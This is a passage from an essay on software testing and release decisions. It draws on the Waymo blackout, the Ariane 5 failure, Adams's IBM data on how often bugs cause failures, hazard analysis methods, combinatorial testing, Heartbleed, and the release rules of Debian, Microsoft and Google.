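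Waymo could have found the problem by simulating a large blackout in which hundreds of cars request help at once, with only as many operators as it had. It could also have rehearsed a blackout with the city's dispatchers. In its answer to the regulator, the company calls the blackout "a novel challenge" and mentions no earlier test on this scale. The city replied that large power cuts and earthquakes "will happen", however companies describe them. It also described an earlier warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the hotline during another emergency, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response.

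Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems mostly right, though making a car wait until somebody answers was also a design decision. Testing the cars alone would not have shown whether the whole service could cope.

Waymo now gets an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and it can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often. These changes address a situation that had already occurred. In July 2026, cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, after its cars had caused backups on flooded streets, Waymo announced a suspension of its San Francisco service and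 stopped it before the next storms arrived (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Suspending service costs money, but it is a sensible policy for conditions that a company hasn't tested well enough.

### Overlooked, assumed away or judged too rare

Kaner's case is the clearest example of a situation that nobody thought of. His colleagues had discussed and reviewed their diagram, and they were worried enough about stack errors to double the size of the stack, but they didn't think of this way to cause one. More time for testing might not have helped, since they would probably have tested other things.

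At Ariane and CrowdStrike, assumptions were the main problem. The Ariane engineers considered whether a value could become excessive and wrongly concluded that it couldn't. CrowdStrike's developers assumed that 12 test cases with wildcards represented the rules they would later write. People can check such assumptions if someone writes them down. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended identifying every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive. It also thought that every critical device should come with a statement of its limits. If such a statement had specified the horizontal velocity up to which the alignment function worked, somebody would have had a reason to compare that limit with Ariane 5's trajectory.

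Waymo's blackout comes closest to a situation that people knew about but judged too rare to prepare for. The company had planned for dark traffic lights and had been through smaller outages. But its public statements don't show that anyone considered a blackout of a third of the city and decided not to prepare for it. Perhaps nobody worked out how many requests all the cars would make in total, in which case the scale of the outage belongs with the things nobody thought of. A company that wrongly dismissed a rare event needs a better estimate of its probability and consequences, whereas one that never thought of the event needs a better way of searching for such events.

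San Francisco supervisor Myrna Melgar told KQED that Waymo's support was adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. The same criticism applies to testing only the most common situations. A blackout that happens once in ten years makes up a tiny part of the operational profile, but it affects hundreds of cars on the day when blocked streets do the most harm. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes Koopman as saying that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

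### Hindsight and the omissions that did no harm

Kaner writes that "in retrospect, it is astonishing" that his team missed the caller who hangs up. Readers of his column will probably agree, but they already know the diagram has a gap when they look at it.

Baruch Fischhoff, who later worked on the fault-tree experiment, measured this effect in 1975. He gave people a description of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34 percent, while those who had read that the British won gave it about 57 percent. The victory seemed more predictable to the second group, although they had no better evidence of how predictable it had been.

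Accident investigators are in the position of the second group. They know that the 21st field mattered and the other 20 didn't. Before the accident, a test for that field would have been one of many easy, reasonable tests that a developer could have written next. The Ariane board was fairly careful about this, noting that the project's reviews had dealt with thousands of problems and potential failures, and that design errors of this type are not easy to detect.

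Accident reports are also limited because nobody writes one when nothing goes wrong. Suppose 90 out of 100 reports on software accidents mention a missing test that would have caught the bug. This is weaker evidence for more testing than it seems, because any program lacks an enormous number of tests, and an equally determined investigator could probably find serious omissions in 90 out of 100 successful projects too. To learn which omissions are dangerous, we would have to compare projects that had accidents with similar ones that didn't.

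According to the Ariane report, the engineers left three variables unprotected, and only one of them caused the failure. That variable had done no harm on Ariane 4, where it couldn't get large enough to cause a failure. Someone who saw only Ariane 4's record might have concluded that protecting it would waste computing capacity, and for Ariane 4 that was correct.

The organizations that write such reports also have interests. CrowdStrike was explaining itself to customers whose computers it had crashed, and Waymo was writing to its regulator. San Francisco's agencies wanted stricter rules and more data from Waymo. Waymo's and the city's accounts mostly agree about what happened, but Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had to move by hand, while the city recorded at least four incidents in which workers did this.

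### Two methods for finding more situations

Safety engineers have developed methods for listing dangerous situations before an accident. One of them, HAZOP (hazard and operability study), began in the 1960s at ICI, a British chemical company. A team states what each part of a design should do and combines this with a fixed list of guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "late" and "other than". For a pipe, the combinations include "no flow" and "more flow". The team asks what could cause each one, what would happen and what protection already exists. Engineers later adapted the method to software by looking at flows of data instead of liquids.

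In Waymo's case, a team might have examined the step in which a car asks an operator for confirmation and gets an answer.

| Guide word | What goes wrong | Possible cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The request never arrives | The mobile network has lost power | The car keeps waiting |
| More | Far more requests arrive than operators can answer | Hundreds of traffic lights go dark | Cars block intersections |
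| Late | The answer comes after a long delay | There is a long queue | Traffic has changed and the answer may be wrong |
| Other than | The answer is meant for a different car | An operator confuses two requests | The car goes when it should wait |

The guide word "more" would lead a team fairly directly to the blackout, but the team would still have to decide how much more. If it imagined only twice the usual number of requests, it might conclude that the operators could cope. Guide words also can't correct a false assumption. "More horizontal velocity" is an obvious combination for a rocket, but the Ariane engineers would have answered that the variable had a large safety margin.

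STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a newer method developed by Nancy Leveson, who also ran the experiment with 27 versions of one program. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even if every component does what its designers intended. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a patient dying because an ambulance is late, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as taxis blocking the street. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls the system, what instructions each controller can give and what information it gets back. A diagram for Waymo would include the cars, the remote operators, the city's dispatchers and the managers who can suspend the service.

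For each instruction, the analysts ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. For example, if the managers never give the instruction to suspend the service, cars keep driving into the blackout. If they give it without a plan for clearing the streets, cars may stop where ambulances need to pass. If they give it an hour late, the queue has already formed. If they lift the suspension too soon, the cars return to intersections that are still dark.

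The last step is to ask why a controller might do one of these things. Managers might suspend the service too late because nobody has told them that the queue is growing. An alert could prevent this, and Waymo added one after the blackout. Dispatchers might be unable to get a car moved because the surge in requests that stalls the cars also ties up the hotline. Something close to this happened. According to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, Waymo told a hearing in March 2026 that the surge had delayed both its remote assistance and its answers on the hotline.

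Almost any method would look very good in this example, as STPA does, because the person using it knows what happened. Comparisons by people who don't know the answer are more informative. In their 2018 handbook, Leveson and John Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, often involving software. In one case, they say, only STPA found the cause of a real accident that nobody had told the analysts about. This is impressive if true, but Leveson and Thomas promote the method.

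Independent results are more mixed. Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner (2015) had 21 students apply STPA, fault trees and FMEA, a method that goes through the parts of a system and asks how each could fail. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements but took beginners longer. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues (2019) compared STPA with FMEA on a car's collision avoidance system. Both methods found nearly all the same types of hazards, though STPA found more software errors and FMEA more component failures.

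These two studies didn't include HAZOP, and they counted hazards or requirements on paper, so they don't show that companies which use STPA have fewer accidents. A longer list doesn't necessarily make a system safer, because a team has limited time and may spend it on hazards that would never cause an accident. The studies are still decent evidence that the choice of method influences which hazards people notice, so a team with the resources has a reason to use two.

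Both methods still rely on people to think of causes. In *"Lack of Imagination" greatest problem with hazard analysis*, posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, Morgan (2019) argued for leaving more of this to computers, which can generate unlikely scenarios at random from a model of the system's surroundings. Morgan also recalled a colleague who tested programs first without their input files and then with empty ones, and regularly crashed other people's work. In a message quoted in the same discussion, R. G. Newbury instead suggested telling many people who do the job every day that something has just failed, and asking them what could happen next. Waymo could have asked San Francisco's dispatchers, who already knew in June how long they might have to wait on the hotline.

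Random scenarios depend on what the designer puts into the model. Suppose a simulated city has 1,000 traffic lights, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, the chance that 300 or more fail on the same day is less than 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰, so the simulator will never produce a large blackout, however long it runs. It would easily produce one if the designer had included a substation that supplies 300 of the lights.

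## Field data on which bugs users meet

Accident reports cover the few failures that somebody thought worth investigating. Far more often, a program crashes, its user restarts it, and nobody investigates. Some companies have kept records of these ordinary failures, and in those records a small share of the bugs causes most of the failures.

### Bugs that one user would wait 5000 years to meet

The best-known study of such records is Edward Adams's *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984). Adams studied whether customers should install a fix for a bug they haven't met yet. Installing it takes time, and the fix may contain a mistake of its own, so it is worthwhile only if the bug would otherwise have caused enough problems.

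Adams therefore had to estimate how often each bug caused a failure. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reports that he examined every failure report for nine of IBM's most widely used products over several years and traced each failure to its origin. He also needed to know how much customers had used the software. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Derek Jones, 2020) explains that IBM had this information because it charged by machine usage, and that most other data on bugs lack it.

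Even the rarest bugs, which strike about once in 5000 years of use, can show up within a few years if a product has many customers. If 1000 customers each run it for five years, their combined use is 5000 years, so a bug that rare will probably turn up. The table gives the averages that Cobb and Mills report for the nine products.

| One user's average wait for a failure from the bug | Share of all bugs fixed | Share of all failures |
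|---|---|---|
| 5000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column follows from the other two. The top row has about 84 times as many bugs as the bottom row, but each bug in the bottom row causes failures about 3200 times as often. The two groups whose bugs cause failures least often contain 61.6 percent of the bugs and cause 2.9 percent of the failures, while the two groups whose bugs cause failures most often contain 1.4 percent of the bugs and cause 53.7 percent of the failures.

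Adams concluded that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance comes from a fairly small number of frequent bugs, which customers find early in a product's life. He thought that once customers had used the code for a total of hundreds of months, a typical user should usually install a fix only after the bug had caused them a problem.

The estimates for the rarest bugs are rough. A bug that appeared once in 5000 years of combined use might easily have a true rate of once in 2000 years or once in 20,000. Jones also calls the data set tiny, though it is one of the few published. But the distribution was almost the same across nine very different products, with 31 to 34 percent of the bugs in the rarest group.

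Evidence from other companies offers some support. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) reports that in several Siemens telecommunications projects, each bug's failure rate was roughly a constant fraction of the next higher one, which also produces a few frequent bugs and many rare ones. In a 2002 letter to customers, Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, wrote that 1 percent of the bugs in the company's error reports caused half of the errors. The letter was not a study, but its figure is close to Adams's.

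### One frequent bug and a thousand rare ones

Suppose a program has one bug that crashes it about once a year for each user, and a thousand others that each do so once in 5000 years. A user can expect one crash a year from the frequent bug and 1000 / 5000 = 0.2 crashes a year from all the others together. Fixing the frequent bug would remove five sixths of her crashes, while fixing 500 of the rare ones would remove one twelfth.

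With a million users, the frequent bug causes a million crashes a year and the rare ones cause 200,000. The proportions are the same, so the company should still fix the frequent bug first. But each rare bug now causes about 200 crashes a year. If one of them also erases the user's files, about 200 people lose their files every year, even though each user's yearly risk is only 1 in 5000. Once the frequent bug is gone, no single fix can remove more than a thousandth of the remaining crashes.

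At these rates, testing leaves most of the rare bugs unfound. If testers ran the program on 100 machines for a year as customers do, they would see the frequent bug about 100 times. They would have only a 2 percent chance of seeing each rare bug, so they would find about 20 of the thousand. A million users would, between them, run into more than 400 of the rare bugs on the first day.

Harlan Mills, an IBM software engineer, concluded that counting bugs is a poor way to measure quality. In *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987) prefer to measure the time between failures, because users see failures, not bugs. Bug counts can even mislead about which modules will fail. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* describes two releases of a large system in which almost all the bugs found before release were in modules that later had almost no failures in operation.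 Perhaps testers had worked hardest on those modules, or customers rarely used them.

Cobb and Mills recommended drawing tests from the operational profile, because such tests tend to find the frequent bugs first. They calculated from Adams's data that the next fix found this way would lengthen the average time between failures 21 times as much as the next fix found by testing for code coverage. They assumed that coverage testing is equally likely to find a frequent bug and a rare one, so the figure is an estimate, not an experimental result. It also doesn't account for severity, so a company whose rare bugs can kill people shouldn't allocate its testing by frequency alone.

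### Fixes that add bugs

Adams's advice to leave rare bugs alone depends partly on how often a fix goes wrong. Suppose each user would meet a bug once in 5000 years, and fixing it has a 1 in 20 chance of adding a new bug that each user would meet once in 50 years. The fix prevents 1/5000 = 0.0002 failures per user per year and adds, on average, 0.05 × 1/50 = 0.001, which is five times as many. Having more users doesn't change this ratio, because it multiplies both numbers. The fix could still be worthwhile if the old bug erased files and the new one only misplaced a button, or if the company could quickly correct its mistake.

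The best figures come from *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011), which covers samples of fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. Depending on the system, at least 14.8 to 24.4 percent of the fixes were incorrect, counting those that didn't fully remove the original bug. Fixes for concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of pieces of code that run at once, were incorrect most often, at 39 percent. In 27 percent of the incorrect fixes, the developer had never worked on the affected files before, which fits Needham's 1969 warning about people who repair systems they don't understand.

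Cobb and Mills make the much stronger claim that most of the failures Adams traced came from attempts to fix earlier failures. That share seems too high for bugs in general. If each fix adds 0.2 bugs on average, then fixing 100 original bugs adds 20, fixing those adds 4, and so on, for a total of 25 extra bugs. Fixes would then introduce a fifth of all bugs. To introduce most of them, each fix would have to add more than half a bug on average. The claim could still be true of failures if the bugs introduced by fixes caused failures unusually often. But Cobb and Mills were promoting a method that replaced debugging with mathematical arguments about the code, so a high figure helped their case.

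### What took Windows NT servers down

Installing a fix can also interrupt service, even when the fix works. On Windows NT 4.0, Microsoft's operating system for businesses in the late 1990s, customers normally had to restart a server to install a package of fixes. Murphy and Levidow (2000), in *Windows 2000 Dependability*, counted these restarts along with every other outage at a customer with 1180 servers.

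The study found that 65 percent of the outages were planned. People took servers down to install or configure the operating system, applications and hardware, or restarted them to prevent trouble. These preventive restarts made up 20 percent of all outages. Application failures caused 21 percent of outages, and failures of the system itself caused only 14 percent.

To find out what caused the system failures, Murphy and Levidow turned to the ones that customers had reported to Microsoft. Bugs in the core of Windows NT accounted for 43 percent. Drivers (the programs that operate devices such as printers) and anti-virus software accounted for 44 percent, and faulty hardware for the remaining 13. Combining the two sets of figures gives

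0.14 × 0.43 ≈ 0.06,

so even perfect core code would have prevented only about 6 percent of outages. As a share of the unplanned outages, which annoy customers more, it would have been about 17 percent.

Murphy and Levidow, who both worked at Microsoft, acknowledge weaknesses in this calculation. It combines outages at one customer with bug reports from many, although restart rates differed by up to a factor of five between customers. It also treats planned outages as unrelated to bugs, although some were for installing fixes, and regular restarts had helped with early releases of NT 4.0, when badly written applications gradually used up memory. Many technical staff couldn't say why they still restarted their servers, except that they believed the machines ran better afterwards. The 6 percent therefore probably underestimates the share of outages that core bugs caused directly or indirectly.

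The bug reports also missed most failures caused by server administrators' mistakes. An administrator who entered a wrong setting would usually correct it without telling Microsoft. When researchers investigated every failure on another operating system, OpenVMS, they attributed half to system management. If the same was true of Windows NT, the core's share of system failures was well below 43 percent, which would lower the estimate again.

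The broader conclusion is still sound. A company that looks only at bugs in its own code will miss most of the reasons its customers' machines stop working. Murphy and Levidow add that recovery time affected customers' access to their servers more than the number of outages did.

### How many conditions must combine

A bug might be rare because it needs an unlikely combination of many settings, in which case testers would have little hope of finding it. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined how many conditions must combine to cause a failure. For example, if a microwave oven's controller fails only when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes, the number is two.

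Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system for scientific data and compared them with earlier studies. In 109 recalls of medical devices, only three flaws needed more than two conditions to cause a failure, and none needed more than four. In an early version of the Mozilla web browser and in the Apache web server, one or two conditions were enough to cause more than 70 percent of the failures, and none needed more than six. In these data, failures in finished products were not harder to trigger than failures in products under development, although the researchers had expected them to be.

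A bug that needs only one condition can still be rare, because the condition may be rare. The warship USS Yorktown lost its computer network after somebody entered a zero in a database field and a program tried to divide by it. The Ariane 5 bug needed only a higher horizontal velocity than Ariane 4 had reached.

If few failures need more than two or three conditions, testers can cover every pair or triple of settings instead of every full combination. Suppose an order form offers home delivery or pickup, payment by card or invoice, and gift wrapping or none. There are eight possible orders, but four of them contain every pair:

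| Delivery | Payment | Gift wrapping |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Card | No |
| Home | Invoice | Yes |
| Pickup | Card | Yes |
| Pickup | Invoice | No |

The saving grows quickly with the size of the program because each test covers more pairs at once. Kuhn and colleagues consider a device with 20 inputs and 10 possible values for each. Testing all 10²⁰ combinations would take about 190 trillion years at one test per minute. There are only 190 × 10² = 19,000 pairs of values to cover, and a single test covers 190 of them, one for each pair of inputs. At least 100 tests are therefore necessary, and one tool covered all the pairs with 180, which would take three hours at the same speed.

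| Combinations covered | Minimum number of tests | Realistic number |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100 | 180 |
| All triples | 1000 | 2000 to 3000 |
| All sets of four | 10,000 | about 20,000 |
| All sets of six | 1,000,000 | 2 to 3 million |

The figures for triples and sets of six are based on the paper's rule of thumb that a practical set of tests is two or three times the minimum size. Computers can easily run 20,000 tests if an automatic oracle checks the results.

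Testing every pair is often not enough. In tests of planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, covering all pairs found more than 80 percent of some kinds of bug but only about half of others. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that pairs found 50 to 97 percent of bugs across studies. The American standards institute NIST, where Kuhn worked, now recommends covering sets of four to six for strong assurance. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* says that in several studies this found every bug that exhaustive testing found, but that it isn't guaranteed to find them all.

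The four orders above would miss a bug that appears only when an order combines home delivery, card payment and gift wrapping. For the device with 20 inputs, 180 tests chosen to cover pairs have about a 1 in 5000 chance of including any particular combination of six values. Even testing every combination of settings can miss bugs that depend on the order of events, such as Kaner's WordStar crash.

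An interviewee in Dr. Dobb's Journal's *Conversations* points out that testers also have to know which inputs matter and divide their values into sensible groups. A tester of Kaner's chi-square program could easily group the values wrongly. Combinatorial testing therefore helps mainly with combinations of things testers have thought of.

Failure reports may also understate how many conditions tests need to cover. If a bug needs ten independent settings and each has a 1 in 10 chance of occurring, customers will meet it about once in 10 billion uses. Even if programs contained many such bugs, hardly any would appear in the reports. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls had enough detail to count the conditions, and the others may have been more complicated.

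### Failures that nobody reports

Field data can only include failures that somebody notices and reports. Users notice a crash, but they probably won't notice if a program underpays their interest by a cent. Many who notice a failure restart the program without reporting it. If only one failure in 100 leads to a report, a bug that strikes each user once in 50 years will seem to strike once in 5000 years. Automatic reports reduce this problem for crashes, but not for wrong answers that look right.

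The number of reports also depends on how many people use a program and what they do with it. Jones notes that a program nobody used would have no reported bugs. Usage also changes over time. *Software Triggers as a Function of Time* (Chillarege and Bassin, 1995) followed a large operating system for two years after its release and found that the kinds of situation that exposed its bugs changed. A company that looks only at the first few months may therefore misjudge which bugs its customers will meet later.

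### Attackers look for rare bugs

Adams's failure rates apply to customers doing ordinary work. An attacker tries to make the program fail, so he can ignore the operational profile and send whatever input causes a failure. In the example with a million users, a rare bug causes 200 accidental failures a year. An attacker who knows how to trigger it over the internet could cause a failure on every machine he can reach, as often as he likes.

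Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, is an example. To test whether a connection still worked, one computer could send another a short text, state its length and ask for the text back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length. An attacker could send one character, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever was next to it in the other computer's memory, possibly including passwords. Ordinary programs state the correct length, so users might never have met the bug. It was in released versions for two years before researchers announced it in April 2014. Within days, somebody had used it to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency.

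Heartbleed required only a mismatch between a message's stated length and its real length. Testing pairs of inputs would have found it if testers had treated the two lengths as separate inputs and checked the response, but testers who think only of honest users have no reason to do that.

Most rare bugs are useless to an attacker. The bug that freezes the shop's order page when somebody types 999999999999999 harms only the person who typed it. A bug becomes dangerous if outsiders can supply the input that triggers it and use the failure to benefit themselves or harm others. So a company can leave many rare bugs unfixed, but it has to consider who could trigger them deliberately, which past failure rates don't show.

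Finding and fixing one such bug doesn't necessarily stop an attacker who knows of another. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 ways of exploiting bugs that software makers didn't know about. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), they estimated that outsiders would discover only about 5.7 percent of a given collection of such bugs within a year. Releasing a fix can also help attackers, because they can compare the old and new code to find the bug. Customers who follow Adams's advice and wait to install the fix until the bug causes them trouble are then exposed to people who know how to trigger it.

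## Release rules and the known bugs they allow

Field data like Adams's only become available after a product ships. Before then, a team has open bug reports, a release date and rough guesses about how much each bug matters. In triage, the team uses these guesses to decide which bugs to fix before the release.

### Four questions about each bug

Eric Sink (2005), in *My life as a Code Economist*, suggests asking four questions about every bug. How bad is it when it happens? How often does it happen? How much work is the fix? How likely is the fix to break something else? The answers to the last two questions can only lower a bug's priority, so a team shouldn't fix an unimportant bug just because the fix is easy.

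Suppose the online shop has 100,000 customers and plans to release a new version in two days. Its tracker contains three open bugs.

| | Double charge | Wrong order | Full address book |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The shop charges a customer twice if she presses "back" while paying | Two purchases made in the same second appear in the wrong order in a customer's history | A wholesaler with 500 saved addresses can't add another |
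| Severity | High | Very low | High for those affected |
| Frequency | 1 in 500 orders | A few times a year | 200 customers |
| Cost of the fix | One day | Ten minutes | Three weeks |
| Risk of the fix | Moderate, because it changes the payment code | Low | High, because it changes how the shop stores every address |

If the shop takes 10,000 orders a week, it will double-charge about 20 customers each week. Fixing this bug is worth a day's work, and worth delaying the release if the payment code needs more testing afterwards. By Sink's rule, the team should leave the wrong sort order in the purchase history unfixed, even though fixing it takes only ten minutes, because hardly anyone will ever see it and even a small change might break something.

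The address book bug is the hardest of the three. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the new code damages every customer's saved addresses. The fix would then damage 2000 address books on average to help 200 wholesalers, so the team should ship the bug, tell the wholesalers about it and test the new code properly for a later version. But the 2 percent is a guess. If the true figure is 0.1 percent, the expected damage falls to 100 address books and the fix looks worthwhile. Sink doubts that trying to make triage more quantitative will be productive. He plots severity against frequency on a whiteboard, mainly to argue for or against a particular bug.

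He had just learned a painful lesson about the fourth question. His company, SourceGear, sold Vault, a program that stores successive versions of developers' code. On 31 October 2005 it released an update with several fixes, none of them urgent. One was a small, simple-looking change for Linux and Mac users, who were a small share of its customers, but it stopped other users from retrieving certain files. SourceGear released two more updates that week and withdrew the fix, so the original bug came back.

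Sink argues that a carefully reviewed list of open bugs should give a company confidence, because it knows the quality of the product it is shipping and there will be "no surprises". This is too optimistic, because the list contains only bugs that somebody has found. The two that SourceGear introduced that October weren't on it. The argument works better as a reason to avoid late changes, since an old bug whose effects the team understands may be preferable to an unfamiliar new one.

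Whether a company should release software with known bugs also depends on how easily it can fix them later. Sink had earlier worked on software for the permanent memory of mobile phones, where nobody could repair a serious bug once it was inside a million phones, so his team spent most of its time testing and fixing bugs. SourceGear's customers could download a new version. The week of the three releases was the company's best ever for revenue.

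### Debian's rule and its exceptions

A team that judges each bug separately may rate its remaining bugs as less severe near the release date than it would have a month earlier. Some projects therefore write down in advance which kinds of bugs must stop a release.

Debian, a free operating system that volunteers assemble from thousands of software packages, makes its release rule unusually public. *Release Critical Issues for trixie*, which covers Debian 13, defines three severities of bug that block a release. A "critical" bug breaks unrelated software or the whole system, causes serious data loss, or opens a security hole on any computer where the package is installed. A "grave" bug makes the package mostly unusable, loses data, or exposes its users' accounts. A "serious" bug violates one of Debian's many listed requirements or, in the maintainer's opinion, makes the package unfit for release.

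Debian's *Release Critical Bug report for testing (forky) for Week 24* listed 585 such bugs affecting the future Debian 14 in June 2026. That number has to reach zero before release, as it did for earlier versions. Debian 6 went from 115 in the last week of 2010 to 2 in early February 2011, and was released a week later. Debian 7 had 468 in October 2012 and was released the following May.

Debian's volunteers can get the count of release-critical bugs to zero without fixing every one. According to Debian's *Policies Overview*, the project can drop a package with a release-critical bug instead of waiting for a fix. A release manager can also exempt a bug, which then no longer counts as release-critical.

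Debian's *Issues to be aware of for trixie* lists 34 severe bugs known to be in Debian 13, which came out in August 2025. LibreOffice, the main office program, could delete a file when someone opened it twice at once on the same computer. The video editor OpenShot didn't start. One bug that could stop a computer from starting dated back to an update of Debian 9, four major releases earlier.

A bug that deletes documents causes data loss, so by Debian's definitions it should have blocked the release. Exempting it was probably still sensible, because the alternatives were to remove the office program that many users depend on or to hold back thousands of other packages until somebody fixed the bug. A release-critical label also doesn't always mean that users will suffer if the bug ships. The list includes two packages with automatically generated files that nobody can properly regenerate from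 the source code in Debian, which violates Debian's free software principles but is unlikely to crash anyone's computer.

Debian publishes its exceptions, which makes them easier to accept. A user who often opens the same document twice can read the list and wait to upgrade.

### Bug bars and error budgets

Microsoft's written rule for security bugs is called a bug bar. It is part of the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices the company made compulsory in 2004, after worms had spread through Windows computers worldwide. The bug bar rates vulnerabilities by what an attacker could do with them and how easily. A bug is critical if it lets an attacker run their own code on a server over the internet without logging in, and usually low if it only lets them crash a program that the user can restart.

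At the start of a project, each team decides how severe a bug must be to block release. Microsoft's published guidance gives the example of a bar that allows no known critical or important vulnerabilities at release, and says teams should never relax the bar once they have set it. Because the team sets the bar before anyone knows which bugs it will catch, nobody has a deadline that depends on setting it lower. AI developers use the same idea when they set capability thresholds before testing a new model.

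The bug bar largely ignores how often ordinary users encounter a bug, which makes sense because attackers trigger bugs deliberately. But the same guidance also allows exceptions. A team can pass its final security review with some problems recorded to be fixed in the next version. If the team and its security adviser can't agree, the team can take the decision to senior executives.

Google's rule for its online services limits failed requests and doesn't require anybody to classify bugs. *Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by Google engineers, describes the rule. Suppose a service has to answer 99.9 percent of requests correctly over four weeks. The remaining 0.1 percent is its error budget. If the service receives 100 million requests in that time, 100,000 may fail. If a bad release causes 60,000 failures, only 40,000 more are allowed. Under a sample policy Google published in 2018,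 a team that has used up its error budget stops releasing new versions, apart from urgent repairs and security fixes, until the service meets its target again.

This follows Harlan Mills's advice to measure failures instead of counting bugs. It also gives developers their own reason to test carefully, since a bad release this week may keep them from releasing a new feature next week.

Companies can use less of the budget on each mistake by releasing in stages. A new version first goes to perhaps 1 percent of users. If more of their requests fail than before, engineers roll it back, which returns these users to the old version. Suppose a new version of the service above fails on 2 percent of requests, and engineers take two hours to notice. About 6000 requests would fail if everyone had received it, but only about 60 if 1 percent of users had.

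Staged release works best against frequent bugs. If 10,000 people try a new version for a day, they use it for about 27 years in total, so a bug that each user would hit on average once in 5000 years of use has about a 1 in 180 chance of appearing. Rolling back a release can't recover a deleted file or undo an injury. An error budget counts all failed requests equally unless the team sets separate targets, although losing 1000 payments is much worse than losing 1000 searches.

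### Windows 2000 and its 63,000 defects

Google can watch a new version fail and withdraw it within hours. Microsoft couldn't do that with Windows 2000, which it finished in December 1999 and sent off to be copied onto discs, so it had to rely much more on testing before release.

Murphy and Levidow put the cost of this testing at $162 million. The testing included eight million machine hours of stress tests, in which computers run under heavy load for long periods. Fifty machines each ran for at least two weeks at a time to expose slow memory leaks, and overnight tests covered 60 kinds of use. In the final weeks, more than 1500 machines ran these tests every night. Microsoft also used early versions on its own production servers, including those that ran its website, and employed a full-time team to read the code.

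A single computer would take more than 900 years to run for eight million hours, but a million office computers would reach that total in one eight-hour workday.

In February 2000, a few days before Windows 2000 went on sale, the press obtained an internal memo by one of Microsoft's Windows managers. The manager wrote that customers did not want to buy products with "over 63,000 potential known defects". According to BetaNews' *Microsoft Rushing to Clean Up the Code*, programmers were rushing to fix more than 60,000 bugs, but the fixes would have to wait for a service pack in the spring. The Register's *Bugs, Gartner and Dell rain on Win2k's parade* (2000) called the headline number "severely misleading".

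The memo's breakdown supports The Register's account. A forum user called doc copied the breakdown from the news site ZDNet in *Cookies & Netscape...again!* (2000), and *You never have to feel bad about your code ever again!* (Maunder, 2000) gives the same figures from PC Week.

| What Microsoft counted | Number | What the items were |
|---|---|---|
| "Postponed" reports | Over 21,000 | Real bugs, requests for new features, and confusion about how something should work |
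| "BugBug" comments | Over 27,000 | Programmers' notes in the code about unfinished work or forgotten problems |
| Warnings from Prefix, a tool that scans code | Over 65,000 | Possible mistakes, of which Microsoft expected about 28,000 to be real |

These add up to about 113,000, so 63,000 can't be the total. In an online discussion among users of the programming language Ada, Kilgallen mentioned a press report that the 63,000 came from a single source-code scanner. That would roughly match the 65,000 warnings from Prefix, but this account is second-hand and the connection is unclear.

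If the headline number did come from Prefix, Microsoft expected more than half of it to be false alarms. Prefix looks for mistakes such as using a variable before giving it a value. The number of such mistakes, even counting only the 28,000 probable ones, doesn't show how often Windows 2000 would fail.

Some commentators defended Microsoft by dividing the number of defects by the size of the program. Maunder calculated fewer than two defects per 1000 lines and thought this "not a bad effort". Kilgallen did a similar calculation and thought the 63,000 defects could only be a partial count. People he knew expected 5 defects per 1000 lines in revised code and 10 in new code, which makes between 200,000 and 400,000 defects in 40 million lines. Neither calculation would help a customer decide whether to install Windows 2000.

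Microsoft answered that "All software ships with issues" and pointed to its unprecedented testing, as quoted in MetaFilter's *Well, the word is out* (2000). Some of the issues were serious. In April, Directions on Microsoft (2000) described a fix for three bugs, including a security hole and one that could corrupt Word and Excel documents. Microsoft had repaired one of the three in Windows NT 4.0 almost a year before it finished Windows 2000. This is awkward because Murphy and Levidow write that the tests for Windows 2000 started from NT 4.0's regression tests, which are rerun to check whether a change has broken something that used to work.

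Still, Murphy and Levidow report that customers submitted proportionally fewer bugs than for any earlier Microsoft operating system. Their paper appeared less than four months after the launch, and both worked for Microsoft, so this is early evidence from an interested party. But it is more relevant than the 63,000 figure because it concerns problems customers had.

### Why Microsoft didn't use a formal criterion

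Statistical methods for deciding when software is reliable enough already existed, and Microsoft used some of them for Office. The Windows team considered them and found the release criteria "impossible to apply".

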